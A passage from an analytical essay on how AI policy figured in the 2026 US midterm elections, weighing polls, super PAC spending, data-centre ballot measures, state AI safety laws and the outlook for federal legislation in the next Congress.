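
The June primary for New York's 12th district was easier to interpret, because all the candidates were Democrats. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so voters hadn't rejected Bores's cause even though Leading the Future could claim to have beaten him.

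### How much did AI matter to the result?

WilmerHale wrote that many factors seemed to have driven the Democrats' victory but that AI "stood out as a newly prominent issue". Chow (2026) wrote in Time's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped to shape key races. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought that AI had decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

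These judgements are compatible, because WilmerHale was describing what candidates talked about and Hashim what determined people's choices. Before the election, Hashim and his colleagues had suggested that AI could matter without being anyone's main concern, by adding to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills, on which voters already tended to prefer Democrats. If so, the question of how many votes AI decided may have no clear answer, since a voter angry about an electricity bill might be voting about AI or about the cost of living.

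It is also unclear whether voters thought the Democrats were better on AI. In the AP-NORC poll from early autumn, few Americans saw an advantage for either party, although Fortune reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Some of that 67% may not trust the Democrats on AI either, and some may dislike everything Trump does.

Climate Power, an environmental campaign group, reported a much clearer result from its own exit poll. Battleground voters preferred Democrats on AI data centres by 21 points, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The election campaign may have created that lead after the earlier AP-NORC poll. But Climate Power asked about data centres, not AI in general, and surveyed voters in battlegrounds, where Democrats had advertised heavily. It also had a reason to publish a favourable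 result.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing districts where candidates ran many advertisements about AI with similar districts where they ran few. But campaigns may run these advertisements where they already expect them to help, so the best evidence would come from a campaign that chose at random where to run them.

### Did laws follow public opinion?

The clearest link between opinion and policy is in local votes on data centres. On midterm election day, voters in ten states voted against the industry on 40 of 41 ballot measures, almost 20 of them in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that large majorities of voters opposed data centres in their community.

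A ballot measure avoids the usual obstacles because people can vote on one question regardless of their party or other priorities. But campaigners tend to propose measures where opposition is already strong, so the 40 victories don't represent the whole country. A local ban also doesn't make AI safer, because the company may build in another town without having to make its systems any safer.

Public opinion had a less obvious influence on the state laws of 2025. In September, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires leading AI companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier and then asked a group of experts for advice, so experts clearly influenced the new law. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, was a long-standing advocate of AI safety and later won a seat in Congress with Public First's support. In New York, the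 legislature passed the RAISE Act, but Transformer reported in December that Governor Kathy Hochul had "gutted" it and was trying to make it more like California's law. Most Americans wanted safety rules, but their support didn't protect the stronger version of the bill.

The federal government responded inconsistently. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote matched public opinion, but state governors and attorneys general from both parties had also lobbied against the ban. In December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws anyway. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order defied voters in both Democratic and Republican states.

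His administration was more responsive on electricity bills. In early 2026 it reportedly drafted a voluntary agreement under which AI companies would pay the full cost of generating power for their data centres, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. Politicians may find it easier to act on a problem that voters see on their bills than on one that few can observe. However, this doesn't prove that public pressure led to the draft.

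Overall concern about AI was no higher in Pew's surveys in 2026 than in 2023, which suggests that concern alone didn't make politicians more active. But more voters came to treat AI as a priority, AI systems improved, and the people building them gave stronger warnings. By October 2026, some company leaders were asking for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Their warnings may have worried the public, and public anger may have made the leaders more willing to accept regulation. Improvements in AI could have caused both the public's worry and the leaders' warnings. So few laws have passed, and so many possible causes changed at once, that nobody can reliably separate their effects.

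The Congress that meets in January 2027 may act sooner. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill within months that mandates testing and requires government approval for the most powerful models. Democrats had won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count, with a few races undecided. They would need five Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators.

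The bill therefore probably depends on Trump's signature. Hashim thinks the defeat has made Trump more likely to sign, because he hates losing and AI companies now have reason to soften their opposition. If a strong law passes, people who voted Democratic because of the economy may have contributed more to it than people worried about AI.
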